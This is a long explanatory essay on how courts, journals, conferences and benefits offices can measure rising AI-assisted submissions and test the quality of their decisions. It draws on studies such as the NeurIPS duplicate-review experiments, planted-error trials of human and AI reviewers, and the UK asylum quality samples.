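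In *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (2018), Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, whose team runs the system, estimated how many of its alerts were false alarms. They had set each chart to have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. Across 135 trusts and 122 patient groups, that still allows up to 17 false alarms a year. Over three years, chance alone could explain 49 of 255 alerts, or 19%.

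In a companion paper, *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) followed 154 alerts that the regulator had pursued. Hospitals reviewed 3,856 sets of patient notes, typically 24 for each alert, and an investigation that included a review of notes usually took about a year. The hospitals found care that could be improved in 69% of cases, problems with how staff had recorded diagnoses in half, and failings that they thought might have affected patients in 25%.

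The 69% may make the alerts look more useful than they were, because a careful review of two dozen files may find something to improve at almost any hospital. The 25% is probably a better guide to how often an alert pointed to serious harm, though the hospitals were judging themselves. The recording problems are a warning for courts and agencies too. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of births, recommends checking the data before investigating anything else, because an alarm shows only that a figure has changed, not that anyone is performing worse.

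An office should also be careful about crediting an alarm for any improvement that follows. Death rates fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert, but hospitals did not receive the letter until about three months after the chart crossed its limit, and much of the fall came straight away. An alarm tends to sound when bad luck has pushed a figure unusually high, so the figure is likely to drop afterwards whatever anyone does. Cecil and colleagues say that this effect and hospitals spotting the problem themselves could each explain part of the fall.

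When a routine figure triggers an alarm at a court or benefits office, it makes sense for a clerk to check first whether the software, the form or the law changed, which can take a morning. Pulling files takes more work and makes sense only if none of them changed.

### Three traps

Recently filed cases look faster than they are because the slow ones haven't ended yet. Shah and Levy illustrate this with a court where half of the cases take 6 months and half take 18. Once all the cases from a given year have ended, their average length is 12 months. But if the data stop in December 2025, only the 6-month cases will have ended among those filed in January 2025. Their average is 6 months, so the court appears twice as fast even though nothing has changed.

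A fair comparison gives every case the same amount of time, so Shah and Levy compared only what happened within 180 days. In their hypothetical court, about half of the cases end within six months in both the old year and the new one, so the comparison correctly shows no change.

A short period includes the newest cases but misses changes in slow ones. If cases that used to take 18 months started taking 24, the six-month figure would not change. A long period would show the delay, but only after a year or two. An office can report several periods side by side, as Shah and Levy do with 90, 180, 270 and 365 days.

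The same mistake can make a journal look better than it is. A paper published in 2025 has had much less time to be retracted than one from 2020, so newer papers will nearly always seem more reliable. The journal should compare retractions within, say, two years of publication.

**Annual reports can miss gradual change when they compare each year only with the one before**, as many do. Suppose filings grow 5% longer each year and an office investigates only yearly rises above 10%. After eight years the filings will be 48% longer, and the office will never have investigated. Large yearly rises can also add up to a surprising total. If the first-quarter rises that Dahl reports for 2025 and 2026 cover the same journals, submissions to them grew by 56% in two years.

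A fixed baseline avoids this. To judge how quickly cases end, Shah and Levy compare recent cases with those from fiscal 2015 to 2019, because the pandemic disrupted the years that followed. A fixed baseline becomes outdated when, for example, a new law creates a new kind of claim. The office can then start a second baseline, but it should record why and keep publishing the old comparison. Otherwise the revision can hide an unwelcome trend, even if nobody intended it to.

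**Once a figure becomes a target, staff work to improve the figure**, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. If managers reward an office for deciding 90% of claims within 30 days, staff can reach the target by taking easy claims first, or by returning a claim for a missing signature to restart the 30 days. If managers demand at least 30 minutes per file, an official can leave the file open on her screen during lunch. This doesn't require large-scale dishonesty, because people under pressure naturally put their effort into what is measured.

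A figure that was a good early sign can stop working just when an institution starts to take it seriously, because staff may game it. Keeping the figures out of individual performance reviews helps, as does calculating them from software logs instead of staff reports. Pairing figures also makes gaming harder. If an official returns claims to restart the clock, the delay figure will improve, but the number of returned claims will rise. Some measures will still need replacing every few years, which conflicts with the need for a long, stable baseline. Keeping a few figures that nobody uses as targets is probably the best way to preserve that baseline.

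### Do institutions recover more slowly before they fail?

Some researchers hope for a more general warning sign that works even when nobody knows what is wrong. The theory concerns *tipping points*, where a small further push makes a system change abruptly, as when a clear lake turns murky. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) compare the system to a ball in a well. When the sides are steep, a nudged ball rolls back quickly. As a tipping point approaches, the sides become shallower and the ball takes longer to return, which researchers call *critical slowing down*.

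The most direct test is to time a figure's recovery after a shock, but that requires a clear shock and a known normal level. Without them, researchers look for indirect signs. As recovery slows, each value resembles the one before it more closely (higher *autocorrelation*), and the swings usually get larger (higher *variance*).

An office with a queue can take longer to recover from a disruption simply because more files arrive, without any tipping point. Suppose staff can decide 1,000 files a month and a computer failure leaves them 400 behind. If 900 new files arrive each month, they catch up in four months. If 980 arrive, they need 20 months. A 9% increase in arrivals makes recovery take five times as long, even though the office was keeping up before the failure.

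An office could measure how quickly it recovers after every holiday closure or annual deadline. This would be most useful where nobody knows the true capacity, as with a journal's volunteer reviewers. If managers already know how many files staff can decide, comparing that number with arrivals is easier and quicker. A fast recovery can also be a sign that reviews are cursory.

The evidence for the general theory is mixed. Dakos and colleagues reviewed 229 studies that applied early warnings to real data, of which 67.8% reported success and 3.4% reported failure. They distrust this result because journals are more likely to publish successes and most of the studies looked back at systems already known to have tipped. A warning sign that also appears in systems that never tip would pass this kind of test but be useless in practice.

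*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) avoided that problem by including honey bee colonies that survived. It used temperature records from ten colonies, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation, and tested how often each sign would correctly identify the collapsing colony in a pair where the other survived. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With daily temperatures, autocorrelation was right 48% of the time and variance 32%. A fall in the average temperature was right 57% of the time, rising to 66% with readings every 20 minutes.

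Ten colonies are too few for precise percentages. But the researchers also simulated colonies that really were approaching a tipping point, and a lasting, statistically reliable signal took about 1,600 days of data to appear. One year was never enough. A court that charted monthly figures would have far fewer data points than a simulated hive measured every day, and its caseload would not stay the same for four years.

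Studies of people are more encouraging, but they are weaker evidence because they were done in hindsight. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used tree rings in old building timber to count the trees that people in the American Southwest felled each year over eight centuries. Autocorrelation rose before four of the five major upheavals in these societies, which had about a 0.4% probability of happening by chance. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) found signs of slowing in 88.2% of dropouts before they left their course. That percentage alone doesn't show how useful the signs would be, because students who stay may show them too.

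Nobody appears to have tested the theory on a court, a benefits office, a journal or an election office. About 12% of the studies that Dakos and colleagues reviewed came from the social sciences, and those covered financial markets and shifts in areas such as politics and transport.

There is also a more basic reason to doubt that it would help. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) point out in *Early warning signals* that some systems change abruptly without slowing down first, and others slow down without any abrupt change. Slow erosion may involve no tipping point. An office that reads each file a little less carefully every year can get steadily worse, and the theory gives no reason to expect a special signal as it does. Some of the models described earlier include a point at which a journal's credibility collapses, so the idea is worth testing on journals with long records. Until someone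 does, an office with limited time would do better to chart plain averages.

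## How can an institution test the quality of its own decisions?

To find out whether its decisions are right, an institution has to examine the decisions themselves. It can send the same case to two separate panels, plant known errors in test files, or decide a random set of finished cases again. A court's filing lengths and docket entries don't show whether its judges decided cases correctly. Reversals on appeal are better evidence, but they miss the mistakes that nobody challenges.

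### Sending the same papers to two panels

In 2014, the chairs of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference tested its decisions by sending about a tenth of the submissions, chosen at random, to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process (26%). Both committees accepted the same 22 papers, and each accepted another 21 or 22 that the other rejected. A rerun with new reviewers would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

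The conference repeated the test in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected from random choices. It found no evidence that reviewing had become less consistent as the conference grew, but the 2014 sample was small. The 95% confidence interval for the change in disagreement runs from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 4, so the two tests could have missed a modest decline in consistency.

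The committees did not know which papers were duplicates, but the authors did because they had to answer two sets of reviews. For 50 papers, they commented only on the copy with the higher scores. A benefits office that decides from written files could avoid this problem by copying the file, but a court that hears witnesses would have to question them twice.

An institution also has to decide in advance what happens when the panels disagree. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the paper had a fatal flaw, and this added 92 papers to the conference. A benefits office could likewise approve a claim if either panel supported it, but a court can't use this rule when each panel favors a different party.

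### Planting known errors

Medical journals have tested reviewers by giving them papers with deliberate mistakes. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which researchers put eight errors in a paper and no reviewer found more than five.

The BMJ, a British medical journal, later ran a much larger trial, with about 600 reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of clinical trials, disguised them, and added nine major and five minor errors to each (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (Schroter, Black and colleagues, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008).

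The trial tested whether a short training course helped reviewers. On the second paper, reviewers who had taught themselves from a training package found one more major error than those without training, but six months later the benefit was no longer clear. With roughly 200 reviewers assigned to each group, the trial could detect a difference of one error.

The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, which may have made them more careful or less. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper. The scores are therefore only a rough guide to ordinary reviewing, but a journal that repeated the test under the same conditions could still learn whether its reviewers were getting worse.

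Recent studies have used planted errors to test AI reviewers rather than human ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, where Litvak had deleted information that a careful reader would ask for.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter because a reviewer who objects to every sentence would find every planted error. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, also tested clean copies of their 30 papers, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found about 60% of the errors in astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. An office that screens files with AI should therefore test its own tool and retest it after every update.

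A benefits office could plant a copy of an old claim, altered so that the stated income doesn't match the payslip, and see whether staff notice. If a claim takes 40 minutes to process, 100 planted ones would take about 67 hours of staff time away from real claimants. Staff may also resent a secret test, so the office should tell them that some files are planted, without saying which, and should use the results to judge the office rather than individuals. Planting a fictitious lawsuit in a judge's docket would be harder to justify. A court could instead give test files to volunteers as an exercise, although volunteers may be more careful than their colleagues. In the BMJ trial, only 48% of the reviewers approached agreed to take part.

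### Deciding finished cases again

The UK's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, routinely samples 2% of its decisions and scores them for quality. The figures below come from *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the official who inspects the immigration system. The last column includes decisions with serious failings on matters such as safeguarding. The last two periods overlap.

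| Period | Decisions checked | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory, but outcome probably right | Probably wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 998 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 3,069 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 3,040 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

The department aims for 75% of decisions to be satisfactory, a target it met in some quarters of 2019 and 2020 under an earlier version of the scoring system. Between the end of 2023 and October 2025, it cut the number of undecided claims by 40%. Judged by the backlog alone, this was a success, but nearly half of the sampled decisions fell short of the department's own standard. Tuckett blames productivity targets, rushed hiring and short training, not AI-written claims. The case still shows how a quality sample can reveal poor decisions when staff are under pressure to decide quickly.

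The sample may also have missed errors. A specialist team separately checked 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked enough evidence and were therefore probably wrong. The check was small and done only once, but appeals would never have exposed those decisions, because the applicants had won.

*A quick one from me on the stats*, a post on an immigration blog, argues that the department scores its own decisions too generously. It compares the 6% of decisions scored as probably wrong with the 39% success rate for asylum appeals that a tribunal decided in July to September 2025. The two figures cover different groups, since only refused applicants appeal, and those with stronger cases may be more likely to do so. But there are other reasons to doubt the scores. Senior caseworkers who checked the work of the scoring specialists rated only 38% of it satisfactory. The department also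 calculated that 62% of decisions in the latest period were satisfactory, which the inspectors could not reconcile with their own figure of 54%.

In a *re-decision sample*, a second official decides a random set of finished cases from the original files, without seeing the first decision. This takes longer than scoring someone else's work, but it is a stricter test because the second official can't go along with the first one's reasoning.

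An institution can best test its decisions where the rules usually produce one right answer. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) runs SNAP, a food benefits programme that bases payments largely on income and household size. States check a sample of cases to see whether they paid the right amount. The national error rate, which includes overpayments and underpayments, was 10.62% in fiscal 2025 (USDA, 2026). From fiscal 2028, states with a rate above 6% will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of benefits, Grocery Dive reports. That gives states a reason to be more accurate, but also to be lenient when they check their own cases.

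### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an office wants to know whether its share of correct decisions has fallen from 75% to 70%. By the usual standards, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (its *power*), and only a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. The number of cases it needs in each period is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

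Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of correct decisions before and after, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and error level.

| Fall in correct decisions | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 75% to 72% | 3,400 |
| 75% to 70% | 1,250 |
| 75% to 65% | 330 |
| 75% to 60% | 150 |

If each case takes two hours to decide again, a sample of 1,250 cases takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The comparison needs two such samples.

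The formula also assumes that the second decision is always right. Suppose the second official is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the first. The two would agree on 70% of yes-or-no cases before the fall and 66% after it. The five-point fall would then appear as a four-point fall in agreement, and the office would need about 2,130 cases in each period to detect it.

A large institution does not need a much larger sample than a medium-sized one. In 2021, NeurIPS reviewed a tenth of its submissions twice, which increased its reviewing workload by about 10%. In 2026 it received 30,709 papers, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that reviewing them took some 184,000 hours. Reviewing a tenth of them a second time would take about 18,400 more hours, while a sample of 1,250 papers would take only about 7,500.

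A small court or journal may not decide 1,250 cases in a year. It can instead sample only the types of case where AI is most likely to have increased the workload, such as civil rights complaints from people without lawyers. Suppose these complaints make up a fifth of a court's docket, and accuracy falls from 75% to 65% in them but stays at 75% in other cases. Accuracy across the whole docket then falls only to 73%, and the court would need about 7,500 cases in each period to detect the change, compared with 330 if it sampled only these complaints. The court should choose the type before seeing any results, because if it tests many types, it will probably find a fall in one of them by chance.

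Small institutions can also pool their samples. If ten courts each contributed 125 cases, they would reach 1,250 and learn whether their decisions had become worse on average. But 125 cases are too few to show a five-point fall in any one court.

### When there is no agreed right answer

Many decisions involve judgement, so two careful people can disagree without either being wrong. Cortes and Lawrence adjusted NeurIPS reviewers' scores for how strict each reviewer was, and estimate that about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Among accepted papers, the scores had no clear relationship with how often the papers were later cited. In 2021, the conference asked the people in charge of disputed papers what had happened. In 48% of the responses, they said the paper was borderline.

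An institution can partly avoid disagreement among reviewers by asking narrower questions. Reviewers may never agree on whether a judge should have dismissed a complaint, but they can usually agree on whether the ruling dealt with the plaintiff's main argument and whether the cases it cites exist. These questions also help detect nominal review, since a hurried official may skip the main argument and still reach the right result. In the Home Office's sample, decisions with poor reasoning and a probably correct outcome were more than six times as common as wrong ones, so an office that counted only wrong outcomes would miss most of the careless work.

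### When reviewers agree because they use the same AI

Both duplicate review and re-decision samples rely on people making their mistakes independently. Suppose two officials each judge 80% of yes-or-no cases correctly and make independent mistakes, so they agree on 68% of cases. Then both start following the same chatbot in the same half of the cases, and it is right 70% of the time. Their accuracy falls to 75% but their agreement rises to 84%, so a test that measured only agreement would show an improvement.

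AI reviewers can be very consistent and still all miss the same errors. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of AI reviewers agreed with each other more often than human committees did in a test modelled on the NeurIPS experiments. When Litvak ran the same models on the same papers again, they found no additional planted errors, but combining all the different systems raised the total found from 71 to 93. A second reviewer who uses the same model as the first may therefore add very little.

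People can also create false agreement without AI, by moving their scores closer to their colleagues'. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) simulates this with ratings from the AI conference ICLR. The simulation changed initial scores the way real reviewers had changed theirs after discussion, but added no new information about the papers. For 2024, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.17 to 0.27, but the share of selected papers that belonged among the best 32% fell from 62.8% to 59.6%. Real discussions can also correct mistakes, which the simulation leaves out.

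The people who decide cases a second time should therefore work alone, without AI or with a different model from the one staff use. A rule against AI may not be enough, since Tuckett's inspectors found that staff had used ChatGPT and Copilot inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. Planted errors offer some protection because the institution knows the right answer and doesn't have to infer it from whether the two decisions agree.

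### Using old cases as a baseline

A test that starts today can detect further decline, but it can't show how much quality has already changed since chatbots arrived. An office can partly measure that earlier change with old files. It could draw random samples of cases from 2019 and 2026, remove the dates and decisions, and have the same people decide all of them in mixed order. If these reviewers disagree with the original decisions more often in the 2026 cases, the office's decisions have probably become less reliable. A change in reviewers' standards could not explain the difference, because the same people would judge both sets.

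The comparison would be imperfect. Reviewers would have to apply the law as it stood when each case was decided, and chatbot prose might reveal which files were recent. Old files may also leave out what a claimant said in person. If the newer cases were harder, staff could make more mistakes even if they were just as careful.

A baseline for past years is harder to get with planted errors, because an institution can't now test the staff it had in 2019. The BMJ is unusually well placed because it tested reviewers two decades ago and published the test papers and descriptions of the errors. It could give the same papers to today's reviewers and compare the scores. But reviewers could find the answers online, and AI models may have learned them in training.

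Software can do some of the rereading of published research. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. The researchers measured how many mistakes it missed by inserting 90 into copies of their own papers. They measured false alarms by checking by hand the 316 possible mistakes it had flagged in a sample of 60 papers. A journal could run the same checker on papers from before and after ChatGPT's release, but it would need to measure both error rates separately for each period, in case the checker works better on one style of writing.

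Archived scores can also provide a baseline. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public ICLR scores to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed each year from 2017 to 2025, and found no clear trend. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS test, it somewhat underestimated disagreement.

Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker studied the scores that reviewers for ICLR, a machine learning conference, gave papers before any discussion. The correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027, while the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458. In their simulations, the chance that ICLR would reject a paper in the top tenth rose from 13% to 25%. The researchers did not test whether AI caused these changes. Much of the deterioration came in the last year, mainly because ICLR had fewer reviews per paper and used a coarser rating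 scale.

The two studies cover different years and also use different scores. Huang had only the final scores, which discussion had already brought closer together. An institution that wants a useful baseline should save each reviewer's first judgement before colleagues can influence it.

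## Who keeps watch now, and what stands in the way?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who chose to collect it and could stop at any time. University researchers studied the US federal courts, four editors studied their own journal, and the software company Silverchair published figures from its submission system. Public bodies have also contributed, including GAO auditors, Britain's immigration inspector and a few courts that publish their caseloads.

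Many estimates of AI use depend on one company, Pangram. Its detector produced figures for federal complaints, Organization Science, ICLR and some FCC comments, and Shah and Levy thank the company for access. If Pangram raised its prices or changed its software, several of these series could be hard to continue.

Academic projects also tend to end when the researchers move on, though repeating one can be cheap. Schmitz and colleagues built their dataset of 84 cases with about $200 worth of AI model use, plus time to check the models' work, and they published their prompts and code. But a newer model might find cases that the first search missed, so a higher count next year would not prove that flooding had spread.

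### A tribunal that studies its own applicants

Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, tracks both its workload and its applicants' use of AI. Its *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,039 applications in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as the record total for the whole of the previous year. At the same pace, the full year would bring about 52,800, 20% more than the year before.

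The Fair Work Commission's president, Adam Hatcher, first suspected AI because of the language in the applications. He now calls it "the only reasonable inference" that AI is the main cause of the growth in applications, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. But the language shows only that applicants use AI, and some of them might have applied without it.

The commission also questioned applicants through an anonymous survey and in-depth interviews (Fair Work Commission, *Privacy notice*, 2026). *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports early results suggesting that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal cases were using AI. The research also supported the idea that AI increases applications. According to Wolters Kluwer (2026), chatbots direct people who can't claim unfair dismissal to another kind of claim, help those who would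 once have given up, and make applicants more confident by assessing their chances. Applicants can describe how a chatbot influenced them, but they may not know whether they would have applied without it.

*Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026) reports that the Fair Work Commission has required everyone who prepares documents with AI to disclose it since 20 October 2026. The commission's *President's statement* (2026) explains that some of its forms have a section for this. The commission could therefore estimate the share of documents prepared with AI every month without a detector. Some people won't admit to using AI, but the commission could use the anonymous survey to correct for that. For example, if 40% of applicants admitted it in the survey and only 25% did on the form, the form would be catching about five users in eight.

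The general manager's statement includes charts of applications and of people representing themselves, but no measure of whether the commission's decisions have become less accurate.

Other public bodies have noticed AI use but studied it in less depth. New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority report similar patterns, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*. In Wales, Rhondda Cynon Taf Council noted a likely increase in AI-written complaints in its annual report on social services complaints (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). Public bodies could easily add a few regular figures to annual reports like this one.

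### Who has a duty to check decisions?

Some public bodies already check decisions routinely. Britain's Home Office reviews a sample of its asylum decisions, and US states must check a sample of SNAP food benefit cases. Each system covers a single programme, and neither was set up in response to AI.

The US federal courts have an AI task force that has written interim guidance, but its job is to recommend policies, according to U.S. Courts' *Annual Report 2025*. The courts' main workload figures are also too broad to show the change that Shah and Levy found. U.S. Courts' *Court Support Staffing* lists criminal cases, criminal defendants and civil cases as the major indicators for district courts. Civil cases fell by 15.6% in the year to June 2025, while the self-represented cases that Shah and Levy count rose by about 32% over almost the same period. Those cases are a small part of the total,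 so swings in mass litigation can easily hide a rise in them.

National audit offices are well placed to do this work, because they are independent of the offices they audit and usually have a legal right to see those offices' files. GAO has examined how the IRS handles mass and AI-written comments, but that was a single review. Governments set up AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, mainly to test AI models, which can't show how carefully a benefits office reads its mail. A publishers' association could collect totals from many journals without seeing any manuscripts. It is unclear whether any country has given one body the job of tracking decision quality across its courts and agencies as AI use grows.

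### Why incident databases miss a trend

AI incident databases record individual events, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice or a lawyer citing an invented case. Whoever writes an entry needs to know roughly when the event happened, what went wrong and how AI was involved. Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases a year and its share of correct decisions falls from 90% to 87%. The court now gets 30 more cases wrong each year, but nobody can enter them in a database because nobody knows which cases they are.

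The number of entries also depends on how hard people look, as with Charlotin's count of invented citations. Even so, the Stanford HAI team used his entries as known examples of AI use when it estimated the trend in ordinary complaints.

### Records that outsiders can't get or compare

Only 54 of the 94 US federal district courts publish a full feed of their docket activity. Those 54 handle about 80% of self-represented cases, so Shah and Levy could still describe the country as a whole. For the other 40, a researcher would have to look up cases in PACER, the courts' online records system, which has long charged 10 cents a page, up to $3 for most documents. Rereading 1,250 cases with ten documents each could cost up to $37,500, unless the courts waived the fees. The free public archive can't replace PACER because it has too few filings from people without lawyers.

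Even the records researchers have can lack basic details. Shah and Levy can't reliably tell whether five complaints from people called Smith came from one person or five, because their data identify litigants only by surname. That makes it hard to count first-time litigants, although Shah and Levy are working on a better source.

State courts handle most civil cases, and their figures are harder to combine. The National Center for State Courts invites courts to send in their caseload data, according to its *Resources for courts*. The National Open Court Data Standards give courts common definitions, and the State Justice Institute has supported those standards in 16 states over four years. According to the institute's *Implementing National Open Court Data Standards in Pilot Courts*, an evaluation found that success depended on supportive leaders, dedicated staff, a designated champion and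 money. Overloaded courts may not have any of these to spare.

Without common definitions, sources can give different answers even to simple questions. MLex reports that self-represented federal filings rose by nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, while Georgetown Law cites data showing a 42% rise from 2008 to 2012. The different years explain part of the gap, and the two counts may also treat prisoners' petitions differently. Someone who compared today's increase with the last recession's could reach opposite conclusions depending on which figure they used.

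Outsiders cannot easily study journals' submissions and reviews, because journals promise authors and reviewers confidentiality. They can study ICLR because it publishes its reviews, which is one reason so much of the evidence on peer review comes from AI conferences. At Organization Science, the editors had to do the analysis themselves. A journal may also break its promise to authors if it sends unpublished manuscripts to an outside detector, though it could still publish totals.

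Leaders also have little reason to publish evidence that their own decisions are getting worse. Figures on rising workload can support a request for more money, while figures on errors invite criticism and give everyone who lost a case a reason to ask for reconsideration. An institution can therefore be open about how many submissions it receives without ever testing how well it decides them. The editors of Organization Science did publish unflattering findings about their journal's reviews, but relying on voluntary disclosure will make institutions look better overall than they are.

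### What AI companies could add

AI companies can see people preparing submissions before any office receives them. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini concern dealings with government. The estimate comes from *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which covers nearly 15 million interactions with Google's AI products over two weeks in April 2026. About 10 million were conversations in the Gemini app or Google's AI search mode, and 1% of those would be about 100,000. In the US, the share of non-work conversations about government services and civic obligations was almost twenty times the share of time people spend on them.

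The two weeks included the US tax deadline of 15 April, which may have raised these figures. They also don't show how many people sent anything to an office. Asking when the passport office opens gives officials nothing to read, unlike drafting a ten-page appeal.

Monthly counts of the documents people draft with chatbots, such as benefit appeals or court complaints, would be much more useful. A sudden rise could warn offices before the documents arrived. Counts by region could also help settle whether AI causes the extra filings, because researchers could check whether filings rose first where people first used chatbots to draft them.

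Privacy limits how detailed such counts can be. Google removed personal details from the conversations, had AI models summarise each one, and discarded the full text. It then grouped similar summaries and dropped any group with fewer than ten users.

A ten-user minimum would hide most small offices. The average federal district court received about 37 self-represented cases a month in fiscal 2025. If a third of those people used a chatbot and a quarter of those users chose the same company's chatbot, that company would see about three users a month per court. It could not publish that monthly figure, but it could publish a yearly count of about 37 users. It could also publish national monthly counts and counts for large regions.

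One company's figures would also be incomplete. Iscenko and colleagues left out Google Workspace, so they missed letters that people drafted with AI in Google Docs, and could not see the content of paid requests from other companies' software. Anthropic and OpenAI publish usage studies too, but with different methods, so nobody can simply add the results together. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* avoids that problem by estimating visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the same way, but visitor numbers don't show what people write.

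### A minimal arrangement

The arrangement in the table combines practices from different institutions and has not been tested as a whole. Each part has some precedent, though often from a field that has little to do with AI.

| Part | What it involves | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | One person or team outside the office's management measures and publishes | Imperial College London monitors death rates at English hospitals |
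| Frozen baseline | The office saves its old figures and definitions, and keeps comparing with them | Shah and Levy compare case speed with fiscal 2015 to 2019 |
| Shared figures | Similar offices count the same three or four things in the same way | The National Open Court Data Standards |
| Yearly quality test | Independent reviewers decide a random sample of finished cases again | SNAP case checks and the Home Office's asylum sample, though the Home Office scores decisions without redoing them |
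| Agreed threshold | A fall of a set size triggers a review automatically | Hospital death-rate alerts, and the SNAP error rate above which states must pay |

The owner should be required to publish the results, good or bad. Otherwise the office could release them only in good years. In the hospital system, the university team raises the alerts and a regulator follows them up, so a hospital can't quietly ignore a bad result.

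An office should save its baseline figures and definitions before it changes its forms or software. The Fair Work Commission is about to remove its paper forms for dismissal claims and will run two case-management systems during the change. A new form can by itself make applications longer or shorter. If the commission doesn't save its old figures and definitions now, it may never be able to separate that effect from the effect of AI.

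Offices could start by sharing the number of submissions, their average length, the typical time staff spend on each and the proportion from people without a lawyer or other representative. Where forms ask about AI use, the proportion of submissions that used it would also be useful, but the arrangement would work without that figure.

The yearly test takes the most work. Deciding 330 cases again at two hours each takes 660 hours, less than half of one person's working year. The Fair Work Commission could begin with its rulings on whether it has the power to hear a claim, which often depend on a narrow question, such as whether the employer dismissed the applicant. It made about 1,400 such rulings from July 2023 to December 2025, or roughly 560 a year, enough to sample.

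The office and the owner should agree on the threshold before they see any results, because afterwards someone can explain away a bad result by calling the year unusual. Suppose 75% of decisions in the baseline sample were correct, and a fall of seven points in a sample of 330 triggers a review. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about 2% of the time. A real fall of ten points would trigger a review about 80% of the time, but a real fall of five points only about 28% of the time.

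Governments can introduce the yearly test in stages. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments audit which services are most exposed to flooding, and their risk matrix could help decide which offices get the test first.

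## Is the extra input harm or wider access, and what do the remedies cost?

Even an institution that measures its workload and errors well has to decide whether it wants fewer submissions. People who welcome the extra input point first to those who never used to send anything. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, Arbel (2025) argues that people don't pursue most of their legal claims because getting help is too hard. AI can help them notice that someone has wronged them, work out who is responsible and ask for a remedy. A tenant who asks a chatbot about mould may learn for the first time that her landlord has to fix it.

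The effort barrier was also a poor filter for merit in many services. Effort can discourage weak papers because an author usually has some idea of how good her paper is, but a benefits form mostly discourages people who find forms difficult. Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that some governments know their procedures keep eligible people from applying, and tolerate those procedures or even maintain them deliberately.

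Measures of decision quality leave out people who are entitled to a payment but don't apply. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled, 300 of them apply, and the office decides 90% of their claims correctly, so it pays 270 people. Then chatbots double the number who apply to 600, and hurried staff decide only 80% of the claims correctly, so the office pays 480. Each decision is less reliable, but the share of entitled people who get their money rises from 27% to 48%.

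Some senior judges share this hope. Markovic's *Equal Justice and Generative AI* quotes John Roberts, the US Chief Justice, as saying that AI tools could "smooth out any mismatch between available resources and urgent needs" in the courts. Markovic expects AI to become an important source of legal help for people who lack it, but thinks the optimists' view is too simple.

Companies use AI in court too. Georgetown Law points to evidence from state courts that they use it in debt collection, where a handful of companies bring most of the predatory suits and try to win by default. A court that discouraged only individuals from using AI would leave them worse off against such companies. Schneier and Sanders likewise judge AI use by who gains power from it. They approve of a citizen using AI to tell a legislator about her own life but object to a lobbyist using it to fake public support.

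### What wider access could cost

The best reply is that a hearing does little good if the decision is unreliable. In the example above, 300 people would have applied even without a chatbot. The office used to pay 270 of them and now pays 240, so 30 people have lost money they were owed and cannot know that a less hurried official would have paid them.

If both sides in a lawsuit submit 40 pages instead of 10, the extra text can leave neither with an advantage and the judge with 60 more pages to read. A report by AI as Normal Technology warns that AI may make legal documents cheaper without making it easier for clients to get the results they want, depending on how institutions respond.

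Arbel worries that a surge in claims could weaken everyone's rights. Courts have historically coped with heavy caseloads by shrinking people's rights, according to Arbel's summary of the article. Arbel would rather give the courts AI tools of their own.

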